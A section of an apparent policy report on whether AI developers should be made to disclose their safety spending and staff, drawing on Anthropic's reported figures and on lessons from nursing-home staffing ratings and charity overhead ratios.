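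Journalists gave more attention to the automation figures than to the safety figure. Both International Business Times and IT之家 led with Claude's 26 percent, and Wheatley concentrated on Anthropic's reasons for tracking the three measures. EconoTimes put the 6 percent in a headline, but more than five weeks after the release, and its short article included no comparison or comment from a critic. So far, this coverage gives little support to the idea that publicity would push companies to spend more. Reporters may have written so little about the safety figure because they could not rank Anthropic against other companies.

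Rival companies have been more willing to exchange figures on their models' capabilities. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before later training teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure, and pass each one only after reaching a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Anthropic published its own record in reply on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's contribution, said that companies rarely share such data, and offered to work on shared measures.

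So one company's disclosure can prompt another's within weeks, even without a law. The flattering figures may have helped. Investors and recruits can see from a falling loss curve that a company is good at building models, whereas a safety share of 6 percent could lead them to ask why it is not 20. Loss is also easier to calculate than a safety share. The exchange therefore gives little reason to expect companies to volunteer their safety shares.

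### What the share offering revealed

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells shares to the public in the United States. The filing is a useful test of existing law because opponents of a new disclosure mandate could argue that securities law already makes companies reveal what matters.

American rules require a company to report its total research and development expense and its number of employees. It must report other workforce measures only if they are material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider them important. No rule requires an AI company to report how much of its research expense goes to safety or how many safety staff it has.

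The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can generally elect a majority of the board. The company's seven co-founders will hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. These arrangements affect who could order Anthropic to spend more on safety, but they do not show how much it spends.

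Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the full filing, lists ten main findings, none of which is a figure for safety spending or safety staff. Mowshowitz writes at length about AI risk and would probably have highlighted such a number, so its absence is some evidence that Anthropic did not provide one. The first finding is that the company plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety, apparently to sound as much like a normal business as possible. If so, companies may have opposite incentives when they write a prospectus and when they write a policy announcement. Anthropic had reason to stress its concern about safety in its September announcement and its commercial prospects in its October filing.

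A lack of money does not seem to be limiting Anthropic's safety spending. Mowshowitz reports that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and had committed to buying roughly $800 billion of compute. If half of that compute went to research, each percentage point of safety's share would be worth $4 billion over the life of the contracts, so an investor might well want to know whether the share was rising or falling.

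The share offering did lead Anthropic to make one important statement about safety. Cotra reports that in early November Anthropic stated in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. The company defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Investors need to know about such a threshold because crossing it could change how the company operates. Securities law can therefore lead companies to disclose facts about safety, but only when those facts also affect the value of the shares.

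A safety figure in a prospectus would also carry more legal weight than one on a company's website. Investors can sue over a materially false statement in a registration document, usually without having to prove intent to deceive. Lawmakers who wanted reliable safety figures could therefore require them in the annual reports of listed companies. That would leave out private developers, and companies' lawyers would review every definition, which might make the figures more careful but less informative.

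### Counting published research instead

Without figures from the companies, outsiders have looked for substitutes. In January 2026 an analyst estimated how much of the research published by three leading developers was about safety. The sample included 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index since 2023. The analyst gave the titles to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. The analyst counted an item as safety research if its safety probability was above 50%, then fitted a trend for each company.

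The results contradicted the companies' reputations. The share of Anthropic's posts about safety clearly fell over time, while OpenAI's share rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. The analyst suggested that anyone who judged OpenAI and Anthropic only by their recent output might rank them equally. The companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did.

Readers quickly found problems with the count. It had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes much of its safety research. One reader used Claude to list 15 missing items and said there were many more, a serious omission from a sample of 86. The analyst accepted the criticism and planned a second version. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers its safety share but isn't evidence that it neglects safety. The count also gave a short blog post the same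 weight as a paper that took ten people a year. The sample included product research, so Anthropic's safety share could have fallen just because its product teams had begun to publish more.

A deeper objection is that companies withhold most of the research that makes their best models more capable, since it would help competitors, but have less reason to withhold safety research. If a company has 100 projects, 10 of them about safety, and publishes 8 of those and 12 of the other 90, safety makes up 40 percent of its publications but only 10 percent of its projects. The analyst had expected successful capabilities research to be published after about six months, but the critic replied that companies rarely release it at all. The critic has the better argument, and a larger sample would not help, because companies chose not to publish the missing papers.

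The count cannot confirm or contradict Anthropic's 6 percent. It is the kind of measure outsiders use when companies release no figures, and companies have some reason to dislike it, because a developer that devoted a fifth of its research to safety but published little would look worse than one that did half as much safety research and published all of it.

### How little outsiders know about the totals

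Even a reliable percentage would be hard to convert into an amount of money, because outsiders know little about what AI companies spend. The research group Epoch AI has compiled cost breakdowns for MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic, the three developers for which it found enough data. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. The Anthropic figures come from press reports about the company's own projections.

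| Costs in millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | included above | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's total spending by adding an expected loss of $5.2 billion to revenue of $4.5 billion. It derived the cost of serving customers from a reported profit margin and the cost of research compute from a reported figure for training. The $2.9 billion for staff and other costs is the remainder, so any error in the other lines changes it too. Epoch AI calls the estimates for Anthropic "somewhat speculative". None of the three columns has a line for safety.

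If the July 2026 estimate had held throughout 2025, 6 percent of research compute would have cost Anthropic about $246 million that year, or 2.5 percent of all its spending. But Anthropic is growing very quickly. If its annual research compute had tripled by July 2026, the same 6 percent would come to about $740 million, and if it had grown fivefold, to $1.2 billion. None of these sums includes salaries. If a fifth of the remainder in the table paid for safety staff, that would have been another $580 million in 2025, more than twice the $246 million for compute.

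Denain and Wu say stock offerings have been the best source of data on research compute, and they hoped for more when OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic sold stock. Even legally required accounts leave gaps. Z.ai's figure covers what it paid other companies for research compute but not what it spent on its own research hardware. Safety's share also depends on whether it is measured in money or computation. Experiments often leave chips idle between jobs, while final training runs keep them busy, so two projects that cost the same can perform very different amounts of computation. If safety research consists mostly of small experiments, its share of computation could be lower than its share of spending.

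Outsiders have to start by estimating how many chips OpenAI has. Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity was equivalent to 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025, with the 2025 capacity split about evenly between research and serving customers. OpenAI promised roughly a fifth of its 2023 capacity to safety work, which by those estimates would be little more than 1 percent of its 2025 capacity.

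Safety's share is harder still to calculate for Google and Meta, because their AI laboratories belong to companies that also use AI to rank advertisements and recommend videos. Epoch AI tries to exclude such ordinary business uses, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, but cannot separate them cleanly and is unsure how much of Google DeepMind's research supports them. Google could separate them using its own records. Until it does, an outsider who knew exactly how much Google spends on AI safety still could not calculate safety's share of the total.

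## Staffing reports by American nursing homes

American nursing homes must report how many hours of nursing they provide, and the federal government uses those hours to calculate a public star rating. No other disclosure mandate is more similar to requiring AI companies to publish their safety headcount. Until 2018, homes reported the hours themselves on a form. Since then, the government has taken them from payroll records, which gave lower numbers.

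According to *Two Decades of Nursing Home Compare* (Konetzka, Yan and Werner, 2021), federal reporting on nursing homes began about two decades ago to help people choose better homes and to give homes a reason to improve. The first goal depends on families, who usually choose a home once and in a hurry. Reporting could still lead homes to improve even if few families looked at the ratings, as long as managers cared about them.

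### How nursing hours became stars

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs public health insurance for older and poorer Americans, launched the Five-Star system for rating nursing homes in December 2008. Each home receives an overall rating of one to five stars and separate ratings for health inspections, staffing and quality measures, such as the share of residents with pressure sores. Inspectors visit each home to determine its health inspection rating. Homes originally supplied the data for their own staffing and quality ratings.

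The staffing rating used two figures, as CMS's *Design for Nursing Home Compare Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2009) explains. One was the number of hours registered nurses worked per resident per day. The other added the hours of licensed practical nurses, who have less training, and nurse aides. Some homes have sicker residents who need more care, so CMS adjusted both figures:

adjusted hours = (reported hours ÷ expected hours) × national average

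The expected hours came from earlier studies that timed how long staff spent with different kinds of residents. CMS then compared the result with fixed thresholds.

| Stars | Registered nurse hours per resident per day | Total nursing hours per resident per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.221 | under 2.998 |
| 2 | 0.221 to 0.298 | 2.998 to 3.376 |
| 3 | 0.298 to 0.402 | 3.376 to 3.842 |
| 4 | 0.402 to 0.550 | 3.842 to 4.080 |
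| 5 | 0.550 or more | 4.080 or more |

Suppose a home with 100 residents reported 360 hours of nursing a day, or 3.6 per resident. If its residents were frail enough to need 4 hours each, the adjusted figure would be 3.45 and the home would get three stars for total hours. If they needed only 3.4 hours, the adjusted figure would be 4.06 and the home would get four stars.

The overall rating started from the inspection rating. A home gained a star if its staffing rating was four or five and higher than its inspection rating, and it lost a star if its staffing rating was one. The top rating for quality measures could add another star. A home with an average inspection rating could therefore reach five stars overall because of figures it had reported itself.

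The form covered only the two weeks before an inspection. Inspectors came unannounced, but about once a year and never more than 15 months after the last visit, so a manager could reasonably guess when the next visit would be. If the home above had average residents and provided 3.80 hours each, one extra aide on an eight-hour shift every day would have raised the figure to 3.88 and earned a fourth star for total hours. The home could add the aide for just those two weeks, or 14 shifts, and the higher figure would stay on the website for about a year.

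### Signs that homes inflated their ratings

Customers responded to the star ratings. Werner and colleagues found in 2016 that one-star homes lost 8 percent of their market share after the ratings came out, while five-star homes gained more than 6 percent. Homes also improved on paper, with the share rated four or five stars overall rising from 35 to 55 percent between 2009 and 2013.

*Winning at All Costs* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018) investigated whether the improvement was real. It combined the ratings of 1,219 California homes over those five years with the homes' financial accounts and with complaints to the state health department. An earlier and fuller version, *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016), reports that three-star homes made an average profit of $10.44 per resident per day and five-star homes $16.88. For a home with 100 residents, the difference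 comes to about $235,000 a year, although good homes may have been more profitable for other reasons. Homes that stood to profit more from a higher rating were more likely to gain stars from their self-reported figures.

The self-reported ratings correlated only weakly with inspection results in the same year (about 0.2) and did not predict better inspections the year after. Among homes with five stars overall, those that had earned five from inspectors averaged about 2.4 complaints. Those that inspectors had rated average, at three stars, and that had gained two more through their own reports averaged about 4.1.

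Han and colleagues point out that inspection ratings stayed flat while self-reported ratings climbed. This is weaker evidence of inflated self-reporting than it appears, because CMS graded inspections on a curve within each state, always giving five stars to the best 10 percent of homes and one star to the worst 20 percent. Inspection ratings would have stayed flat even if every home had improved. Among homes with four inspection stars, those that raised their overall rating received fewer complaints, which suggests that some of their improvement was real.

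Estimates of how many homes cheated are rougher still. Han and colleagues first picked out records that looked honest because the home's rating had not risen after self-reporting and it had received few complaints. They used these records to predict the highest rating a home could plausibly reach given characteristics such as its size and ownership. Of the 3,033 remaining records, each covering one home in one year, 184 (about 6 percent) exceeded the prediction. A looser statistical standard gave 12.5 percent. Some homes may have exceeded the prediction honestly, by hiring far more nurses than similar homes. The researchers also analyzed staffing and quality measures together, so their results do not show how much of the inflation came from staffing.

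Sharma, Konetzka and Smieliauskas (2019) looked at staffing alone, comparing the staffing that homes reported with their spending on staff, before and after the star ratings began. The two should rise and fall together, because a home that adds nurses has to pay them. After 2008, the link between spending and reported hours of licensed practical nurses weakened in every type of home they examined. For registered nurses, it weakened among for-profit homes with many residents on Medicaid, the insurance for people with low incomes.

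This is what one would expect if homes had begun to report nurses they were not paying for, but it doesn't prove that they did. Changes in wages could also weaken the link. If homes were inventing hours, they should have preferred to invent them for registered nurses, whose hours counted towards both staffing figures, yet the change was more widespread among practical nurses. The comparison is still useful to a regulator, because a home that overstates its staffing has to falsify two sets of records to pass.

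### What payroll records revealed

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required a better source of staffing data. CMS began collecting data through the Payroll-Based Journal in 2016 and started using them for the ratings in April 2018. Homes now report the hours each employee works every day, with an identifying number that lets researchers follow the employee over time. *Staffing Patterns in US Nursing Homes During COVID-19 Outbreaks*, which used the data, describes them as based on auditable payroll and contract records. The reports are due 45 days after the end of each quarter.

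Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019) analysed a year of these records from more than 15,000 homes and found lower staffing than the homes had reported themselves. In Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019), Grabowski says the likely reasons are that payroll records are harder to exaggerate and that staffing around inspections had been abnormally high. In the daily data, staffing rose around the inspection and returned to normal after the inspectors left.

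Some homes may have lied on the old form, and an auditor could have caught them. But a home that brought in extra staff for the inspection could fill in the form truthfully and still mislead readers, so the remedy was to make the reports cover the whole year.

The daily records also showed how often each home met the staffing level CMS expected, given how much care its residents needed. Fifty-four percent of homes met the expected level of total staffing on less than 20 percent of days, and 91 percent met the expected level of registered nurses on less than 60 percent of days. The law required only a registered nurse for eight hours a day and a licensed nurse at all times, not the levels CMS expected.

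Nursing homes had much lower staffing on weekends than on weekdays. *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019) tracked about 15,650 homes in 2017 and 2018 and found an average of 3.85 nursing hours per resident per day, including 0.66 hours (40 minutes) from registered nurses. Total hours were about 17 percent lower on weekends, and registered nurse hours were 38 percent lower. The 40-minute average therefore hides the difference between about 44 minutes of registered nurse time per resident on a weekday and 28 on a Saturday or Sunday.

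Inspectors had not made up for the poor data. *The Need for an Economically Feasible Nursing Home Staffing Regulation* compared homes' staffing with a benchmark based on their residents' needs. Total nursing hours were below the benchmark in 60 percent of inspections, but inspectors cited homes for insufficient nursing staff in only about 3 percent. They did so almost as often when staffing was above the benchmark as when it was below.

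### Whether staffing and residents' health improved

The rise in ratings before 2018 is poor evidence that homes hired more nurses, because nobody can tell how much of it came from new staff rather than exaggeration and good timing. A penalty that CMS introduced in 2018, once it had daily records, provides better evidence. A home with seven or more days in a quarter without a registered nurse would get only one star for staffing. KFF Health News reported that 1,387 of 15,616 homes received one star that July because they lacked registered nurses on too many days or could not provide data to show otherwise.

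*Assessing the Impact of Enforcement and Compliance* compared homes at risk of the downgrade with other homes, before and after the change. Compliance and staffing levels both rose more in the homes at risk. This comparison guards against the mistake in the restaurant-grade research, where illness had also fallen in places without the new grades.

The HHS Office of Inspector General also found that after CMS announced the penalty, 27 percent fewer homes reported days with no registered nurse, while 7 percent more reported days with some registered nurse time but less than the eight hours the law required. The penalty applied only to days with no registered nurse hours, so a home could avoid it with a single short shift. Residents were presumably better off with a nurse for three hours than with none. Some homes may also have kept the same nurses and begun recording their hours properly.

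CMS was not using the payroll data to enforce the eight-hour requirement at the time. Homes responded to the threat of a bad public rating. This is the most encouraging result in the nursing-home research for supporters of disclosure, though it concerned one failing that homes could fix by scheduling a nurse.

It is much less certain whether residents became healthier. *Nursing Home Compare Star Rankings* found only a weak association between a home's stars and its residents' preventable hospital admissions and emergency visits. Even the effect of nursing hours on health is hard to measure, because homes with sicker residents tend to employ more nurses. Earlier studies of that effect had mixed results, and Mukamel, Saliba and colleagues (2024) reexamined it using payroll data in *The Relationship between Nursing Home Staffing and Health Outcomes Revisited*.

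Illinois offered nursing homes a bonus of up to $38.68 a day for each Medicaid resident, with better-staffed homes receiving more. A home with 100 such residents could earn up to $1.4 million a year. HealthDay's *Policy Incentivizing High Staffing of Nursing Homes May Improve Patient Health* (2026) reported that Andrew Olenski and colleagues found a modest improvement in patients' health. If such large payments produced a modest gain, publishing a staffing figure would probably do less for residents' health.

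### Changes to the rating since 2022

CMS has gradually added measures to the star ratings to cover aspects of staffing that the average did not show. The inspector general had found that 65 percent of the days on which homes reported too few nurses fell on weekends. In January 2022 CMS began publishing weekend staffing and staff turnover, and in July it included them in the ratings.

The staffing rating now combines six measures worth up to 380 points, according to CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023). Total nursing hours and registered nurse hours are worth up to 100 points each. Weekend hours, turnover of all nursing staff and turnover of registered nurses are worth up to 50 each, and administrator turnover is worth up to 30. A home now needs five staffing stars, instead of four, for staffing to raise its overall rating. CMS also now penalizes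 homes that have no registered nurse on four or more days in a quarter.

A regulator can measure turnover from ordinary records, without asking homes who has left. CMS counts people as having left if they had been working regularly and then did no work for at least 60 days in a row. A home therefore can't improve its figure by delaying the paperwork for a resignation. It could confuse the count by giving all its employees new identifying numbers, so CMS discards the turnover figure when everyone appears to leave on the same day.

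A home could also get a higher rating if it lacked valid turnover figures, because CMS then scaled up its points from the other measures. For example, a home with 200 of the 250 points for staffing levels and the minimum 20 points for turnover would have 220 points and three stars. Without the turnover data, CMS would scale its 200 points up to 304, enough for four stars. CMS announced that from April 2024, homes that failed to submit staffing data or submitted erroneous data would get the lowest turnover score.

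The measures still leave out day-to-day swings in staffing. A home with 4 hours of care per resident every day has the same average as one that alternates between 3 and 5. *Incorporating staffing instability in the nursing home Five-Star Staffing Composite* used 2023 data to simulate adding these swings to the staffing ratings of 13,641 homes, and found that 21 percent of the ratings would change under a conservative approach. CMS still calculates the staffing rating from payroll records in 2026. The ratings it planned to post around 5 February used staffing data up to the previous September, according to CMS's *Care Compare Five-Star Ratings of Nursing Homes* (2026).

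### The minimum that never took effect

After fifteen years of star ratings, the Biden administration decided that publication was not enough, and in May 2024 CMS adopted a legal minimum for staffing. Every home would need a registered nurse on site at all hours and at least 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day, including 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides. In 2009, a home with 0.55 registered nurse hours, after adjustment, earned five stars for that measure.

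Bloomberg Government's *HHS Moves to Kill Biden-Era Nursing Home Staffing Standards* (2025) reported that Republican-led states and industry groups sued over the staffing minimums. Federal courts in Texas and Iowa struck them down in 2025, and that July Congress barred CMS from enforcing them until the end of September 2034. CMS then repealed them, effective 2 February 2026. CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025) argues that a single national minimum ignored local shortages of nurses and could have forced rural and tribal homes to close. The repeal restored the older requirement of a registered nurse for eight hours a day.

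The disclosure rules survived the repeal of the minimum staffing standards. The repeal even kept the part of the 2024 rule that requires public reporting of the share of Medicaid payments that goes to care staff, according to Manatt's *Trump Administration Repeals Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities*. Requiring nursing homes to report their staffing evidently provoked less opposition than requiring a minimum level. This history gives some support to the worry that a legislature may accept disclosure in place of stronger rules, although here the government did try to go further.

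Figures reported under the surviving payment rule may be hard to interpret. The Center for Health Care Strategies' *Understanding Nursing Home Spending and Staff Levels* describes an analysis of more than 12,000 homes, in which the median home spent 23 percent of its revenue on nursing staff. Homes with many Medicaid residents spent a far larger share than average but provided the fewest nursing hours. For example, a home that receives $200 a day per resident and spends 30 percent on nurses has $60 for them, while one that receives $400 and spends 20 percent has $80. The share that AI companies spend on safety would be just as misleading for comparing companies of very different sizes.

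### What would carry over to AI staff

Nursing hours are easy to define because a state board decides who is a registered nurse, a shift has a beginning and an end, and the home knows how many residents it has. AI safety researchers have no licence and often no fixed hours. OpenAI's team changes could alter its apparent safety headcount without changing anyone's work, whereas a nursing home cannot turn other employees into registered nurses by renaming their department.

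Even the nursing definition covers more than direct care. CMS counts the hours of the director of nursing and of nurses with administrative duties as registered nurse hours, and did so in both the 2009 and the 2023 rules. An hour a nurse spends on schedules therefore raises the figure as much as an hour spent with residents. An AI company could use a similar rule to count safety managers, policy staff and people who write about safety for the public. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include them, and separate job categories would let readers choose for themselves whom to count.

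AI companies also have no obvious equivalent of a resident to divide by. The number of capabilities researchers might be the most informative denominator, but lawmakers would then have to define that group too.

The strongest lesson from nursing homes is that existing business records are harder to manipulate than figures prepared for a regulator. A home keeps payroll records because it has to pay people and withhold their taxes. An employee left off the payroll will complain, and a made-up employee either costs the home money or leaves it with accounts that don't match. At an AI company, payroll records would at least show who works there and when they leave.

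To measure turnover, a company could give an auditor a confidential list of its safety researchers at the start of each year and publish how many still worked there a year later. Suppose 100 people were on the list, 30 left, and the company relabelled 40 engineers as safety staff. Its headcount would rise to 110, but the turnover figure would show that it had lost 30% of its original researchers. The company could still pad the first list, but closing or renaming a team would not change the figure. Researchers who moved to product work within the company would still count as retained, so they would need a separate check.

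A company that had to report its headcount on 31 December could lend engineers to the safety team for the month, much as nursing homes added staff around inspections. An annual average would prevent this but could hide a shortage when staff were needed most, which is often the weekend in a nursing home and might be the weeks before a model release at an AI developer. A developer in a hurry could move its testers to other work during those weeks. A rule could require a separate staffing figure for the weeks before a release and treat a missing figure as the worst possible one.

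Other parts of the system would not work in such a small industry. CMS can rank about 15,000 homes, sort them into tenths and look for suspicious patterns. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so one company's reorganisation could shift the industry average, and a regulator would have to examine each company individually. CMS also based its highest thresholds on an earlier study, which had identified staffing levels below which residents were at substantially greater risk of poor care. AI regulators have no comparable study of how many safety researchers a developer needs.

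## Overhead ratios of American charities

American charities have to publish how they divide their spending, so they are a closer comparison than nursing homes for an AI company required to publish the share of its spending that goes to safety. Donors tend to approve of spending on a charity's programmes and to resent its overhead, which is spending on administration and fundraising. For years the main rating organisations built that preference into their scores. Many charities reported less overhead than they had, and some probably cut spending they needed.

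### How a tax return became a score

Most charities of any size file Form 990 every year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, and anyone can ask to see it. One page of the IRS's *Form 990* (2022) lists types of expense, such as grants and salaries, and has columns for programmes, for management and general costs, and for fundraising. Readers can then calculate:

overhead ratio = (management and general costs + fundraising costs) ÷ total expenses

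The rest is the programme ratio, so a charity with 20 percent overhead has a programme ratio of 80 percent.

Some expenses clearly belong in one category, such as a fundraising consultant's fee or the salary of someone who only runs programmes. Others require judgement. Laurie Styron, who runs the rating organisation CharityWatch, gives the example of an executive who spends half the year on programmes, 20 percent on management and 30 percent on fundraising (Styron, 2021, *Busting the Myths of "The Overhead Myth"*). The charity divides the executive's pay in the same proportions, so half of it counts as overhead.

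The IRS pays little attention to these columns. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, it audited only about 1.3 percent of nonprofits a year, and the form is read mainly by rating agencies, donors, funders and journalists. Under its *BBB Standards for Charity Accountability*, the BBB Wise Giving Alliance, a charity monitor, expects a charity to spend at least 65 percent of its total expenses on programmes and no more than 35 cents on fundraising for each dollar it raises. Charity Navigator, the largest rater, used to convert expense ratios and other financial measures into points, which determined a rating of up to four stars, according to Baker Tilly's *Navigating Charity Navigator*. These standards are private, so a charity that misses them can lose a rating or a seal of approval but has not broken the law.

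### Whether donors care about overhead

The BBB Wise Giving Alliance surveyed more than 2,100 American adults in December 2023. Its *Wise Giving Guide* (2025) reports that 76 percent called it very important for monitors to review how a charity spends its money, while only 57 percent said the same about whether it measures and communicates its achievements.

Uri Gneezy, Elizabeth Keenan and Ayelet Gneezy tested what donors do in a field experiment, which they published in 2014. Uri Gneezy describes it in Behavioral Scientist's *The Psychology of Overhead Aversion*. An education foundation wrote to 40,000 people who had given to similar causes, asking them to support a $20,000 project. The researchers divided them at random into four groups of 10,000:

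- The first group received an ordinary request.
- The second learned that a private donor had already given $10,000.
- The third learned that the donor would match each dollar they gave, up to $10,000.
- The fourth learned that the donor's $10,000 would cover all the overhead, so that every dollar they gave would go to the project itself.

The fourth group gave the most, mainly because more people in it donated. Science's *Simple tweak could nearly double the amount you give to charity* reported that people were almost twice as likely to donate, and gave 75 percent more money, when someone else paid the overhead.

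The offer changed who paid for the overhead but not what the project cost to run, which suggests that donors want to feel they personally helped and are not just avoiding inefficient charities. A charity can therefore win donations by presenting the same costs differently. But the experiment did not ask donors to compare the published ratios of different charities, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Overhead Spending Has Little Impact on Giving, Study Suggests* describes research in which overhead mattered relatively little to donors. Charity managers may fear a bad ratio more than its effect on donations justifies.

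### Charities that reported no fundraising costs

The Nonprofit Overhead Cost Project, run by the Urban Institute and Indiana University, examined tax returns for 2000. Among charities that received at least $50,000 in private contributions, 37 percent reported spending nothing on fundraising. More than 18 percent of those that raised $5 million or more reported the same, according to The NonProfit Times' *Study Finds Reporting Problems In Fundraising*.

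Some of these zeros were legitimate. A charity may belong to a group of legally separate organisations in which one does the fundraising for all and reports the cost on its own return. The project's researchers visited nine organisations to find out how the errors arose (Hager, Pollak, Wing and colleagues, 2004, *The Quality of Financial Reporting by Nonprofits*). Two had reported no fundraising costs, and both reports were wrong, although outside professionals had prepared them. One of the two employed a part-time grant writer and sent out fundraising letters.

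Salaries are usually a charity's largest cost, but only three of the nine organisations kept staff time records that could be used to divide salaries among the columns, and only one used them that way. Even at that organisation, the fundraiser charged the hours spent writing grant applications to the programmes that would receive the money. At most of the others, one or two people estimated once a year how everyone had divided their time.

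The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Study Examines Causes Behind Reporting Errors on Federal Tax Returns* said the project found that charities sometimes hid costs deliberately, but just as often lacked the resources to track them. Poor records alone should produce errors in both directions, yet Hager and colleagues found that virtually all the errors made overhead look smaller, which they attributed to pressure from funders. Poor records left room for judgement, and charities had good reason to use it in their own favour.

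*Expense misreporting in nonprofit organizations* (Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman, 2006), a larger statistical study, supports this by showing that misreporting explained at least some of the zeros. Misreporting was more common where managers had more to gain from low reported costs, through their own pay or through donations. It was less common at charities that used an outside accountant, and it declined after accountants adopted a stricter rule on costs that serve two purposes. Outside accountants evidently reduce misreporting but don't eliminate it, since they had prepared both of the false zeros in the case studies.

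*Manager Pay Level Drives Misreporting of Nonprofit Financial Performance* (UT News, 2020) describes research in which lower-paid managers were much more likely to inflate the programme ratio than equally mission-driven managers on higher pay. The researchers' explanation is that people who have given up income for a cause feel entitled to bend the rules for it. Penalties on the manager deterred misreporting better at high-paying organisations, while penalties on the organisation worked better at low-paying ones. AI companies pay very well, so making a named executive answerable for the safety figure might work better than fining the company.

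### Moving the ratio with one letter

The stricter accounting rule covers joint costs, which arise when one activity serves two purposes. A charity may count part of a fundraising letter as public education if the letter asks readers to do something for the cause besides giving money. Advice to see a doctor about certain symptoms can meet this requirement, but facts about a disease alone do not.

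Suppose a heart charity spends $10 million a year, including $2 million on fundraising letters, and receives $8 million in contributions. It adds a page to the letters urging readers to have their blood pressure checked, then counts half the cost of the letters as education.

| | Letters counted as fundraising | Half counted as education |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes | $6 million | $7 million |
| Administration | $1 million | $1 million |
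| Fundraising | $3 million | $2 million |
| Programme ratio | 60% | 70% |
| Fundraising cost per dollar raised | 37.5 cents | 25 cents |

The charity missed both of the Alliance's spending standards before the change and meets both after it, though it spends the same amount and sends the same number of letters. The new page may do some good. The Alliance generally looks more closely when a charity counts more than half the cost of its appeals as programme spending, so this charity would narrowly avoid that scrutiny. If it paid its fundraising company mainly by commission, the accounting rule would generally require it to count the whole cost as fundraising.

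### The starvation cycle

False reports mislead donors, but actually cutting overhead to improve the ratio can also make a charity worse at its work. Gregory and Howard (2009), in *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, described how such cuts could perpetuate themselves. Funders expect unrealistically low overhead. Charities feel they have to comply, so they spend too little on overhead such as computers, training and financial staff, and report even less than they spend. Funders take these low figures as normal and expect the same or lower next time.

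Gregory and Howard worked for the Bridgespan Group, which advises nonprofits, and based their account mainly on interviews, earlier research and four youth charities. The four charities reported overhead of 13 to 22 percent, but their actual overhead was 17 to 35 percent. All four had government contracts that allowed no more than 15 percent for indirect costs. Administering a government grant cost another Bridgespan client about 31 percent of the grant's value, but the funder allowed only 13 percent. At a network of youth programmes with outdated data systems, programme staff spent a quarter of their time collecting data by hand.

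Styron objects that many of the examples used in this argument are not overhead. Training for programme staff and computers for programmes count as programme costs on Form 990, so a charity can pay for them without raising its overhead ratio. This weakens the popular version of the argument considerably, but the objection does not apply to a finance department or a chief operating officer, which do count as overhead.

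*Anatomy of the Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (Lecy and Searing, 2014) is the main test of the theory with national data. Using tax returns from 1985 to 2007, it found that average reported overhead fell from 20.9 to 18.3 percent of expenses, a drop of $26,000 a year for a charity with a $1 million budget. Administrative spending fell by 3.8 percentage points, while fundraising rose by 1.2. Staff wages and professional fees shrank as a share of spending, and executives' pay grew.

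The theory predicts this fall, but Lecy and Searing could not tell how much of it came from real cuts and how much from changes in reporting. Their yearly estimates also fit poorly with the idea that online ratings caused the fall. After adjusting for charities' size and field, they estimated that overhead had fallen 1.9 points from its 1985 level by 1993. GuideStar, which publishes charities' tax returns, started in 1996, and Charity Navigator in 2002. Overhead reached its lowest point in 2003 and then rose slightly, just as ratings were becoming easy to find. Funders could have applied pressure without these websites, but most of the decline came before the period of greatest publicity.

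Altamimi and Liu tested whether low overhead harms a charity's work, first in a 2019 conference paper and then in a full article that shares the title *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* with Gregory and Howard's. The full article used data on American arts and cultural charities from 2008 to 2018. More overhead was associated with better programme results up to a certain level and with worse results beyond it. This supports both the claim that a charity can spend too little on overhead and donors' suspicion that it can spend too much. However, the result comes from one field, and well-run charities may differ from others in many ways besides their overhead. The evidence that charities misreport is much stronger than the evidence that the ratio has made them less effective.

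### The raters change their minds

In June 2013 the heads of GuideStar, Charity Navigator and the BBB Wise Giving Alliance published an open letter, *To the Donors of America* (Taylor, Harold and Berger, 2013). They called overhead "a poor measure of a charity's performance" and argued that many charities should spend more on it. They asked donors to consider transparency, governance, leadership and results as well, but granted that at the extremes the overhead ratio could help expose fraud and poor financial management. In its announcement, GuideStar (2013) was more cautious and rejected overhead only as the sole measure.

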